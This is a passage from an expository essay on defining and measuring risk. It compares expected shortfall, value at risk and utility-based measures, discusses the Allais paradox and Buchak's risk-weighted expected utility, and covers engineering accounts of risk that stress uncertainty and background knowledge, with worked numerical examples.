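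Commercial ratings use both families. Guo and colleagues report that Standard and Poor's and Fitch rate bonds and similar securities mainly by the probability of default, while Moody's mainly uses expected loss. Morningstar ranks investment funds by an expected utility, with u(W) = 1 − 1/W², where W is final wealth as a multiple of the original investment. This formula ranks a fund with an even chance of gaining 25% or losing 20% equal to a sure loss of about 4.7%, although the fund gains 2.5% on average. Morningstar calls the result a risk-adjusted return.

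Herdegen and colleagues compare the families by what happens as the stakes grow. They call a measure sensitive to large losses if any position that might lose money becomes unacceptable once it is scaled up enough. Value at risk fails this test, as one would expect from C. More surprisingly, expected shortfall fails it too.

Suppose a gamble has a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 96% chance of gaining 400. The worst 5% of cases are the 4% that lose 100 and 1% that gain 400, so their average is zero, and so is the expected shortfall. If the stakes are a thousand times as large, there is a 4% chance of losing 100,000, but the expected shortfall is still zero. The original gamble is also acceptable under the entropic measure with t = 0.01, but it becomes unacceptable once the stakes are more than about 3.2 times as large.

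Positive homogeneity causes the failure because it makes the required capital proportional to the size of the position. A position that needs no capital at one size therefore needs none at any size. A homogeneous measure can be sensitive to large losses only if it rejects every position with any chance of a loss. Herdegen and colleagues consider that impractical, because a firm that had to be certain of staying solvent would pass very high costs on to its customers.

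They show that expected utility is sensitive to large losses for many common utility functions, roughly those where the harm from a growing loss eventually outweighs the benefit from a growing gain. A straight-line utility function isn't one of them. The gamble above gains 380 on average, so a risk-neutral agent, whose utility function is a straight line, likes it more the larger it gets.

This result counts against expected shortfall as a limit on trading, where large possible gains accompany large possible losses. It matters much less for floods and reactor accidents. Herdegen and colleagues find that expected shortfall is sensitive to large losses if we consider only positions that offer no gain, or only those that don't gain on average. Value at risk remains insensitive to large losses under either restriction.

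### Mixtures and the independence axiom

Expected shortfall also violates the independence axiom. At the 95% level, B has an expected shortfall of 100 and C has 200, so B is less risky. Suppose a coin toss gives you a sure loss of 1,000 on heads and one of these two prospects on tails. With either prospect, the worst 5% of cases all lose 1,000, so both mixtures have an expected shortfall of 1,000. Independence requires the mixture with B to be less risky, since the heads branch is the same for both.

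Diluting prospects can even reverse their order. C has an expected shortfall of 200 and D has one of 100. But if there is only a 10% chance of facing the chosen prospect, and otherwise nothing happens, D becomes a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 5% chance of gaining 80, and its expected shortfall is still 100. C becomes a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, and its expected shortfall falls to 20. Someone who chose by expected shortfall would pick C in advance, then wish they had picked D once they learned that they had to face one of the prospects. They would pay to switch, although they had learned nothing new about C or D.

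This is a defect in a decision rule because someone choosing between B and C, like the traveller choosing a city, has no reason to consider a branch that is the same whichever they choose.

A regulator setting a capital requirement, by contrast, is deciding how large a reserve the whole firm must hold, so the reserve has to cover the heads branch too. If a firm has an even chance of losing 1,000, it needs about 1,000 to get through the worst 5% of cases, whether the rest of its business resembles B or C. That reserve would also cover the worst that B or C could do. On this reading, the tie at 1,000 is the correct answer to the regulator's question.

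Still, some failures under mixing are awkward even for a regulator. Doing nothing has an expected shortfall of zero, and so does a gamble with a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 96% chance of gaining 400. If a bank tosses a coin to decide between them, it has a 2% chance of losing 100, a 50% chance of breaking even and a 48% chance of gaining 400. The worst 5% of cases no longer include any gains, so the expected shortfall rises to 40, and the bank would need capital for the coin toss even though it would need none for either option alone.

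Weber found in 2006 which measures avoid this. Suppose that a random choice between two acceptable positions is always acceptable, and that a random choice between two unacceptable ones is always unacceptable. Föllmer and Weber report that, under mild conditions, any measure that depends only on the probability distribution and responds to cash one for one must be based on an expected-utility threshold. These requirements are weaker than independence. By Cominetti and Torrico's theorem, requiring full independence leaves only the entropic measures and expected loss. Also requiring positive homogeneity leaves only expected loss.

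The measures that satisfy both Weber's weaker requirements and all four coherence axioms are called expectiles. They come from a utility function with a single bend that weights each unit lost more than each unit gained. If losses count ten times as much as gains, the capital requirements for A, B, C and D are 10, about 53, about 92 and about 84. C is the riskiest, as it is under expected shortfall, but its score is now less than twice B's.

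How a measure behaves under mixing also affects how supervisors check banks' forecasts. A measure is elicitable if there is a way to score forecasts of it against actual outcomes that gives the most accurate forecast the best score on average. This is possible only if mixing two positions with the same risk produces a third with that risk. Expected shortfall fails this condition, as the coin toss shows. Gneiting argued in 2011 that elicitability is crucial for testing a bank's model against its record, but Acerbi and Székely later disagreed.

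A capital requirement also becomes more like a decision rule once banks respond to it. A trader who must keep expected shortfall below a limit will look for the positions that earn the most within it, so the limit helps determine which risks the bank takes. Herdegen and colleagues cite research arguing that a utility-based measure does more than value at risk or expected shortfall to restrain investors who become risk-seeking when they face losses. If a limit ignores the size of the rarest losses, or lets gains offset them, such investors can still take the positions the regulator wanted to prevent.

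## Attitude to risk as something separate from utility

Expected shortfall doesn't change the size of each loss, but it gives the worst cases more weight than their probabilities would. A regulator has practical reasons for doing this. If an ordinary person may rationally do it too, caution doesn't come only from how bad the outcomes are. Two people could then agree on every probability and on the worth of every outcome, and still rationally disagree about a gamble. Expected utility theory rules that out, because it holds that probabilities and utilities determine the value of every gamble.

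### Two reasons for refusing a gamble

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather guarantee himself $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory gives both of them a concave utility function for money, although only Alice values the second $50 less than the first.

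Bengt Hansson (not the Sven Ove Hansson who listed the five senses of "risk") makes the reverse complaint in an older story, from *Risk aversion as a problem of conjoint measurement* (1988). A decision analyst offers a gambler who wants a copy of a new book either one copy for certain or an even chance of none or two. The gambler takes the one copy, and does so again when the analyst raises the prize to three. The analyst concludes that he must be averse to risk, since he has passed up an average of one and a half copies. The gambler replies that he has a temperament for taking risks, but a second or third copy is practically useless to him.

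If one copy is worth 1 unit of utility to him and three copies are also worth 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 and the sure copy has 1. So expected utility theory correctly predicts and explains his choice, but his concave utility function alone doesn't make him risk-averse. Bob is risk-averse, and it would be a mistake to attribute a concave utility function to him. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) retell Hansson's story with a copy that the gambler already owns and loves. They suggest that its value is mainly sentimental, so selling the spares wouldn't make the gamble worthwhile.

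*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) makes a similar point with three bets of equal expected utility. One is a coin toss to win 10 or lose 1, and another is a coin toss to win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001.

A defender of expected utility can reply that utility is just whatever number represents a person's preferences among gambles. On that definition, there is no further fact about how much Bob values the second $50. Wakker's *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (1994) describes this as the dominant view since the 1950s. The definition removes the disagreement, but Stefánsson and Bradley point out that we often want to say someone chose an option because it had the highest expected utility, and to use utilities to advise people who haven't chosen yet. Both uses require utilities that exist before the choice. Wakker also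 suggests, in a comparison he admits is speculative, that mass became a central concept in physics only when different ways of measuring it gave the same answer.

Stefánsson and Bradley also concede to the defender that, unless critics can measure utility without assuming expected utility theory, their claim that Bob values money linearly may be literally meaningless. The French economist Maurice Allais found an objection that avoids this problem because it depends only on what people choose.

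### The Allais choices

In 1953 Allais proposed two choices, with prizes in francs that later writers converted to dollars. We can describe both using a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, bolder | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
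| Second choice, bolder | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. As Buchak describes their reasoning, the riskier option in the first choice might leave them with nothing when they could have had a million for certain. In the second, they will most likely get nothing either way, so a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize seems worth taking.

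No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, preferring the sure million means that

u($1m) > 0.89·u($1m) + 0.10·u($5m),

and subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m).

But preferring the bolder option in the second choice means that

0.10·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m).

The two inequalities contradict each other, no matter how sharply the utility function curves. The preferences also violate independence. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so they should not affect the preference, just as the tails side of the traveller's coin should not. But changing what those tickets pay reverses the preference.

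Allais's second example, now called the common-ratio effect, is simpler. In a version from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people choose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, which should leave the preference unchanged under expected utility theory.

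No scale of disutility makes expected disutility agree with the choices of someone with these preferences. Anyone who equates risk with expected disutility can call the person irrational, or accept that a reasonable person sometimes picks the worse-scoring option even when only the prizes and their probabilities matter. They can also redescribe the outcomes, for instance to include regret at having passed up a sure million.

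### How often people choose this way

Experiments give mixed support to the claim, common among decision theorists, that most people have the Allais preferences. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". The usual test compares the number of people who violate expected utility in Allais's direction with the number who violate it in the opposite direction, taking the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second. Violations in Allais's direction were clearly more common in 38 experiments and opposite violations in 16, with no systematic difference in the other 27.

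How often the pattern appears depends heavily on the experiment's design. It appears most often when the prizes are large and hypothetical, the middle prize is close to the top one, and the experimenter states each option as a simple list of probabilities. Blavatskyy and colleagues list the results of each experiment in a manuscript of the review. When John Conlisk offered hypothetical millions in the standard format, 44% of participants showed Allais's pattern and 7% showed the opposite one. When he presented the same gambles in three steps, 11% showed Allais's pattern and 17% the opposite one. In laboratory sessions run by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, 29% showed Allais's pattern with hypothetical millions, but only 7% did when they could win a real top prize of about $28.

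The opposite of Allais's pattern tends to be more common when the riskier option in the first choice makes the best and worst outcomes about equally likely. In Allais's version, the best outcome was ten times as likely as the worst. In one experiment with similar probabilities, 56% followed the opposite pattern and 3% followed Allais's. Both patterns violate expected utility, but this result counts against the idea that people simply overvalue certainty.

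The evidence for the common-ratio effect is somewhat stronger. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) found the effect in 85 of 143 designs, no systematic effect in 43, and the reverse effect in 15.

Some of these violations may be mistakes. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a careless or hesitant person is more likely to pick the option they like less in the second pair than in the first. If most people truly prefer the safer option, such errors alone will produce more violations in Allais's direction than in the opposite one. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this bias by asking 900 participants to value the options. They found no evidence of a systematic preference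 behind the effect.

That result is now in dispute. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that the valuation method is itself biased. Using a stricter test on existing data, they find that the effect "remains highly prevalent". McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, report patterns across both of Allais's examples that fit neither expected utility nor its leading alternatives.

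Expected utility therefore describes many people's choices imperfectly, but the experiments don't identify a single replacement. They also can't show whether the Allais preferences are rational. That depends on whether someone who understands that these preferences conflict with the independence axiom could still have a good reason for them.

### Weighting outcomes by their rank

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allais himself proposed adjusting a gamble's expected utility for its standard deviation and skewness. This contradicts the claim that risk is the same thing as expected utility, because it makes riskiness a second quantity that a person trades off against expected utility.

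Other theorists kept the weighted average but changed the weights. The simplest way is to replace each outcome's probability with some function of it, but Wakker explains that this leads people to prefer worse gambles. Suppose someone squares every probability. A sure $100 keeps its full value, because 1 squared is 1. An even chance of $100 or $101 is worth only a quarter of $100 plus a quarter of $101, or $50.25, although it never pays less than $100.

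The economist John Quiggin solved this problem in 1982. His theory of "anticipated utility" applies the function to the probability of getting a given outcome or anything better. The weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability, so economists call such theories rank-dependent. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility applies the same formula to a person's degrees of belief, and she defends it as an account of rational choice.

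We can build up her rule from a gamble with two outcomes. Its expected utility is the utility of the worse outcome plus the possible improvement, multiplied by the probability p of getting it:

EU = u(worse) + p·[u(better) − u(worse)].

Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is the agent's risk function:

REU = u(worse) + r(p)·[u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r never falls as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, rising slowly at first and steeply near certainty, the agent gives less weight to possible improvements and is risk-averse in Buchak's sense. At the extreme, an agent who gives no weight to any improvement that isn't certain judges every gamble by its worst outcome.

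Suppose that Bob values money linearly and that r(p) = p² for him. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth ¼ × 100, or $25, to him. The square-root agent also values this gamble at $25, but would value it more highly after receiving some extra cash, while Bob's valuation would stay the same.

With more outcomes, we climb from the worst to the best one step at a time. In Buchak's example, a gamble has an even chance of paying $1, and otherwise it is equally likely to pay $2 or $4. The agent is sure of the first dollar, has a probability of ½ of getting at least a second, and has a probability of ¼ of getting another $2 on top of that. For Bob the gamble is worth 1 + (½)² × 1 + (¼)² × 2, or about $1.38, although it pays $2 on average. In general, if the outcomes x₁ to xₙ run from worst to best and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better,

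REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The even chance of $100 or $101 is now worth $100.25 to Bob, so he prefers it to a sure $100, as he should.

We can score the test prospects in the same way, with utility equal to money. B's worst outcome is −100, and it has a 90% chance of an outcome 100 higher, so Bob's score is −100 + 0.81 × 100 = −19. C scores −1,000 + 0.9801 × 1,000 = −19.9, and D scores −100 + 0.25 × 180 = −55. Expected shortfall also fits the formula. At the 95% level, it is the negative of the score of an agent with linear utility whose r stays at zero until p reaches 0.95 and then rises linearly to 1.

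| Prospect | r(p) = p | r(p) = p² | r for 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sure loss of 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B: 10% chance of losing 100 | −10 | −19 | −100 |
| C: 1% chance of losing 1,000 | −10 | −19.9 | −200 |
| D: even chance of losing 100 or gaining 80 | −10 | −55 | −100 |

Both cautious agents find A the least bad. But Bob finds D by far the worst, while the agent who cares only about the worst 5% of cases finds C the worst. An agent with a convex risk function therefore doesn't necessarily have a special dread of rare disasters.

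The rule also allows the Allais preferences, though r alone isn't enough to produce them. With linear utility and r(p) = p², the bolder option in the first choice is worth 0.9801 × 1 + 0.01 × 4, or about $1.02 million, so Bob would turn down the sure million. With the same r but utility equal to the square root of money in millions, the bolder option scores about 0.992, compared with 1 for the sure million. In the second choice, the bolder option scores about 0.022, compared with 0.012 for the safer one. This agent has the Allais preferences because raising the chance of a million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight it gets, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

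A convex r cannot produce the opposite pattern, since it always gives more weight to the last percentage point of probability before certainty than to one lower down. The experiments in which the opposite pattern was more common are therefore evidence against convex risk functions as a description of most people. They don't refute Buchak, because she allows any r that never decreases and is describing what rationality permits.

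### Can we measure the third ingredient?

Buchak's theory needs a way to separate utility, belief and r using only a person's preferences. Wakker's method measures utility by comparing trade-offs. Suppose Bob is indifferent between a coin toss that pays $190 on heads and nothing on tails and one that pays $100 on heads and $30 on tails. He is also indifferent between $280 on heads with nothing on tails and $190 on heads with $30 on tails. In both cases, an extra $90 on heads makes up for losing $30 on tails. Heads pays more than tails in all four gambles, so it has the same weight in each, whatever that weight is. So going from $100 to $190 is worth as much to him as going from $190 to $280. We can therefore learn something about the shape of his utility function without assuming that he maximises expected utility.

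Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, shows how to separate r from belief once we know a person's utilities. Suppose someone doesn't care whether a $1 prize is on heads or tails. Whatever their attitude to risk, they must think the two equally probable, or they would want the prize on the more likely side. If they value money linearly and will pay at most 10 cents for the bet, r(½) must be 0.1. If we took their betting prices as their probabilities, we would have to conclude that they give heads and tails a 10% chance each.

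These methods answer the objection that Bob's claim about money is meaningless. They also allow for a person who would accept 3 units of utility in place of an even chance of 10 units or nothing, a preference that is impossible on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale. For that person, r(½) is at most 0.3.

Whether it is rational to have such an r is a separate matter. Buchak argues that even when we know how much we want each outcome and how likely each act is to bring it about, we must still decide how far to put a guaranteed minimum ahead of the chance of something better. Expected utility theory requires everyone to decide this in the same way. Her critics reply that people who violate independence may abandon their own plans halfway through, or that their caution loses its point over many repeated bets.

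Wakker, who favours rank-dependent utility, regards its sudden changes of weight as its main weakness. Suppose Bob has an even chance of winning $100 or some other prize. Each extra dollar in the other prize adds 75 cents to the gamble's value for him while that prize is below $100, but only 25 cents once it is above $100. The probabilities and Bob's desire for money stay the same, so it is hard to see why the weight should change exactly there.

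If Buchak is right, the equation loses its connection to choice, which is one of its main attractions. If the figures are read as units of utility, the four test prospects all have an expected disutility of 10, but an agent with r(p) = p² has good reason to prefer A to D. One repair is to equate risk with risk-weighted expected utility with the sign reversed, which gives 10, 19, 19.9 and 55. That restores the connection to choice, but it still assigns a risk of 10 to a sure loss. Another is to measure risk by how far risk-weighted expected utility falls below ordinary expected utility, which gives 0, 9, 9.9 and 45, the same figures as Cillo and Delquié's penalty for spread. The sure loss then has no risk, as in everyday speech. But by this measure nobody who maximises expected utility faces any risk, so it is better understood as the amount by which risk lowers a prospect's value for a particular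 agent.

### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that an aversion to risk differs from an attitude to concrete outcomes such as sums of money, but they disagree with her about what kind of attitude it is. Buchak holds that the risk function r represents neither belief nor desire, because we try to make our beliefs fit the world and the world fit our desires, and we do neither with r. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that Bob does try to make the world fit his attitude to risk, so by Buchak's own test his aversion to risk looks like a desire. He would rather have $50 than a bet worth $50 on average, so he refuses bets and hedges the ones he has.

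They therefore do without a separate risk function and let people have desires about chances. Their theory builds on that of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which assigns desirability to propositions, and adds propositions such as "the chance that I get $100 is one half". Suppose Bob values money linearly, so he gives $100 a desirability of 1 and $50 a desirability of 0.5. He can still give a half chance of $100 a desirability of only 0.25.

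Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory would require that figure to be 0.5. Stefánsson and Bradley trace this requirement to an assumption they call "chance neutrality", that once we know whether an outcome happened, we shouldn't care how likely it was. They regard this as a claim about what is worth caring about, which consistency alone can't justify. For instance, someone might think it matters that a patient had a fair chance of a scarce treatment, even if another patient received it.

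On this view, a person's attitude to risk can vary from one good to another. A professional gambler may be risk-neutral about money and extremely risk-averse about his health. Buchak's formula gives each agent a single risk function, r, so the difference has to come from his utilities.

The theory also suggests caution in reading the experiments. Stefánsson and Bradley cite median prices that people gave for various chances of $100.

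| Chance of $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median price | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |

If these people value money linearly, the prices imply an r that is above p for small chances and below it for large ones, so r isn't convex throughout. But the prices measure only the rate at which these people trade money for chances, not how their desire for either one rises with the amount.

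Stefánsson and Bradley's other objection to Buchak involves two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You are equally confident that each will land heads, so her rule gives the same value to a bet that pays $10 on either coin. Many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin. In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, the bets differ because the fair coin definitely gives a half chance of winning, while the trick coin gives either no chance or certainty. Suppose someone gives $10 a desirability of 1, $5 a desirability of 0.7 and a half chance of $10 a desirability of 0.6. This person prefers a sure $5 (0.7) to the bet on the fair coin (0.6), and prefers that bet to the one on the trick coin, which is worth the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5.

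The explanation awkwardly implies that Bob should prefer the trick coin, which has a desirability of 0.5 for him, to a half chance of the prize, which has a desirability of only 0.25. The person in the example can have ordinary caution and prefer the fair coin only if they value the first $5 more than the second. Part of their caution therefore comes from diminishing utility, which accounts for all of it in expected utility theory.

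Stefánsson and Bradley's agents still maximise expected desirability, so a defender of the equation could adopt desirability as the measure of utility. The equation would still rank prospects as the agent does, but a safety engineer could no longer work out the risk by multiplying probabilities by harms. When the chances are known, the theory assigns a desirability directly to the whole prospect. The badness of C is then however much the agent dislikes a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which need not equal 1% of the badness of losing 1,000.

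## Accounts of risk that reject the number or the probability

Most of the measures described so far turn a prospect with known probabilities into a single number. Many risk analysts object that one number leaves out too much, especially when the probabilities are little better than guesses. Some philosophers object to using probability itself. They think one event can be a greater risk than another even when both are equally bad and equally probable.

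### Probability "and" consequence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}.

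Kaplan and Garrick reject the phrase "probability times consequence" because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely minor loss, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They prefer "probability and consequence". Multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding the results gives only the average damage. They want analysts to report the whole distribution, which they draw as a risk curve showing the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage.

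| Prospect | Chance of losing at least 10 | At least 100 | At least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sure loss of 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B: 10% chance of losing 100 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| C: 1% chance of losing 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| D: even chance of losing 100 or gaining 80 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The area under each curve is the expected harm. It is 10 for A, B and C, and 50 for D because the curve leaves out D's possible gain. D is at least as likely as B to cause a loss of any given size, so D has the greater risk of loss. Every other pair of curves crosses. Kaplan and Garrick say that when curves cross, the risks are different but we can't readily call one bigger.

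They knew that an analyst could remove the difficulty by applying a utility function to the damage and taking the average, but they thought this made risks comparable "only at the cost of a great loss of information". They suggested instead showing the decision-maker the curves for two designs and asking whether the safer one is worth the extra money.

However, B and C could differ and still contain the same amount of risk. Kaplan and Garrick have a good argument against using expected harm as a full description of a risk, but someone who equates risk with expected disutility can accept that argument and still use expected disutility to measure how much risk there is. An engineering textbook, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, combines the two ideas by giving the triplets as the general definition and allowing analysts to calculate various measures from them, including the expected value.

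A list of scenarios also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of, as critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other". An analyst can estimate its probability by applying Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to the years of experience so far, in which nothing in the category has happened. This partly answers an old complaint by O'Driscoll and Rizzo, quoted in *Out of sight but still in mind*, that risk analysis is "essentially a weighting of possibilities already known". But the analyst still has to guess how much damage an unimagined accident would do.

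### Consequences, uncertainty and knowledge

The risk researcher Terje Aven defines risk as consequences together with uncertainty about them. In *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, he separates this concept from any description of it. People face risk when they drive, whether or not anyone has estimated the probability of a crash. To describe the risk, an analyst lists the possible events, their consequences, the probabilities, any uncertainty that the probabilities don't cover, and the knowledge behind all of these.

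The background knowledge includes assumptions that may be wrong. For example, an analyst might estimate the probability of deaths on an offshore platform by assuming that the structure can withstand a certain load in an accident. If the structure fails at a lower load, the estimate is too low, and nobody could tell this from the number alone.

Aven and Flage proposed rating an uncertainty as high if the assumptions greatly simplify the situation, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. Under their proposal, the uncertainty matters only if changing the doubtful factor would change the expected impact.

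Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that analysts can use such criteria to rate their knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful study can produce weak knowledge if it has few data. Analysts can also give a range of probabilities. A range of 25% to 50%, for instance, means that the event seems at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than one head in one toss.

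Suppose two analysts assess different pumps, and the failure of either pump would cost 100. The first pump has a familiar design, with records of 100 failures in 1,000 years of operation, so its analyst puts the chance of failure this year at 10%. The second has a new design and no records. Its analyst guesses that such pumps fail in either 1% or 19% of years, considers the two figures equally likely, and also arrives at 10%. Both pumps look like prospect B, with an expected harm of 10. They differ in Aven's description because the first estimate is based on much stronger knowledge than the second.

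Aven also objects that Campbell's definition of risk as expected disutility makes the decision-maker's preferences part of the risk. Some decision-makers can't or won't state a utility function, and Aven thinks we should still be able to describe the risks they face.

Risk also involves more than uncertainty. A 2002 report from the British Cabinet Office defined risk as uncertainty of outcome. Aven objects that the number of road deaths in a country varies little from year to year, so by this definition the risk is small even if many thousands die. Kaplan and Garrick give an example of uncertainty without possible harm. If a rich relative has left you either $1 million or $2 million, you are uncertain how much you will get, but you would hardly say you faced a risk.

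The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined risk in 2009 as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Aven doubts that risk is an effect, and asks whether people who have not defined their objectives face no risk. He expects experts to interpret the definition in many ways. One possible reading, that the effects are the consequences and we judge them against the objectives, brings the definition close to his own.

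Aven (2012), in *The risk concept*, reports that over the previous 15 to 20 years definitions of risk had shifted from probability to events, consequences and uncertainty, though expected values still had a strong influence. Aven (2026), in *Conceptualizing and characterizing risk*, extends the criticism to economists, who commonly describe risk by expected values, variance, value at risk and objective probability distributions. He wants them to consider the state of knowledge and potential surprises as well. This criticism applies to rival measures as much as to expected disutility, because calculating the variance or value at risk of B and C also requires the 10% and 1% probabilities.

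### Whether probabilities can express ignorance

A defender of expected utility can reply that probabilities already express what we don't know. Kaplan and Garrick largely agree. They write that when there is too little data, there is "nothing else one can do but use probability". They distinguish an event's frequency, which is how often it would happen over very many trials, from its probability, which is how confident someone is that it will happen. An analyst who doesn't know the frequency can assign probabilities to its possible values. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) describes the result as a curve that is wide when there is little evidence and narrows to a spike when there is a lot.

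The analyst of the new pump has done this crudely, and the extra information affects several decisions. If the new pump fails in its first year and the owner repairs it, the analyst becomes 95% confident in the higher frequency and raises the estimated chance of another failure from 10% to about 18%. For the familiar pump, one more failure hardly changes the estimate.

If a firm installs ten pumps of the same design, the expected loss is 100 for either design. But the chance of four or more failures in a year is 1.3% for the familiar design and 5.2% for the new one, because if the new design is bad, all ten pumps are bad. If disutility is the square of the total loss, the expected disutility is 19,000 for the familiar design and about 26,300 for the new one. So weak knowledge can increase expected disutility without any separate rating.

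It also makes research more valuable. Suppose a safeguard that prevents failure for a year costs 12. Neither owner should buy it, because the expected loss is only 10. But if the owner of the new pump learned that its failure frequency was 19%, buying the safeguard would save 7 on average. The chance of learning this is 50%, so the owner should be willing to pay up to 3.5 to find out the frequency. The owner of the familiar pump would gain almost nothing from more research.

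Aven would answer that the figures of 1% and 19% are guesses too, and that the true frequency may not be among them. He also thinks an unknown frequency makes sense only when there is a population of similar cases. Pumps form such a population, but he sees none for a possible terrorist attack. An analyst assessing an attack has only a degree of belief, and Aven considers it meaningless to be uncertain about one's own degree of belief. The analyst can only report it along with the knowledge that supports it.

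Such a report helps in deciding whether to trust an estimate, but Aven's framework has no formula for turning the report into a choice. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* warns against dismissing an extreme outcome as improbable when the probability rests on weak knowledge. That is sensible, but weak knowledge can also make a probability too high, and the new pump may turn out to be the more reliable one. Extra caution therefore needs another reason, such as the judgment that underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. A utility function can express that judgment if underestimating is worse because of its consequences.

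If someone must choose one pump for one year and can't learn anything first, the two pumps have the same expected utility. Many people would still prefer the pump with the records, just as many prefer to bet on the fair coin rather than the trick coin. Their preference is an objection to equating risk with expected disutility, unless they are mistaken or care about something that the analyst left out of the outcomes.

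Decisions also need a ranking. An agency that can afford to repair only one of two dams has to choose between them, even if their risk curves cross. Kaplan and Garrick accept this, and argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation and that a decision-maker should choose the option with the best mix of costs, benefits and risks. They expect the analyst to describe the risks and the decision-maker to weigh them. But if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the choices will be the same as if someone had calculated expected utilities, even though the analyst didn't describe the risk as a single number.

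### Does risk depend on what we know?

The Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define risk. Kaplan recalls that the committee gave up after four years and advised authors to explain clearly whatever definition they chose. Risk is hard to define partly because people disagree about whether it exists in the world or depends on someone's knowledge.

Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said there was no risk in reaching inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer, although two rational people with exactly the same evidence must assess it the same way.

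The sociologist Eugene Rosa defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, Aven and Renn (2009) objected that if risk is a state of the world, we can't call it high or low, or compare the risks of different options. They proposed that risk "refers to uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity, with respect to something that humans value.

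Rosa (2010), in *The logical status of risk*, replied that a definition combining what exists with what we know about it contradicts itself. He still defined risk as a state of the world that doesn't depend on anyone perceiving it. Aven and Renn (2010), in *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, said that he had misrepresented their argument. They granted that keeping what exists separate from what we know about it was attractive, but still thought their own definition avoided difficulties that his did not. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by all three for the view that risk exists objectively, while any description or measurement of it is at best something people can agree on.

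Aven and Renn are right that we need to compare risks, but their definition doesn't determine which of two activities is riskier when one has worse consequences and the other has greater uncertainty. Expected disutility gives a complete ranking, but only relative to someone's probabilities and preferences. It would give different amounts of risk for the man at the mailbox and for the people who knew about the snake.

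### Events that could easily happen

Philosophers have recently focused on the risk of a particular event, such as a plane crash, rather than the risk of a whole prospect. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) identify the orthodox view as the claim that the risk of an event is its probability given the evidence. They mostly set severity aside by comparing equally bad events, and they doubt that it affects how we ordinarily talk about the risk of an event. For example, a plane crash is so bad that its expected harm could plausibly be greater than that of sitting next to an irritating passenger, but it would be misleading to say that the risk of a crash is greater.

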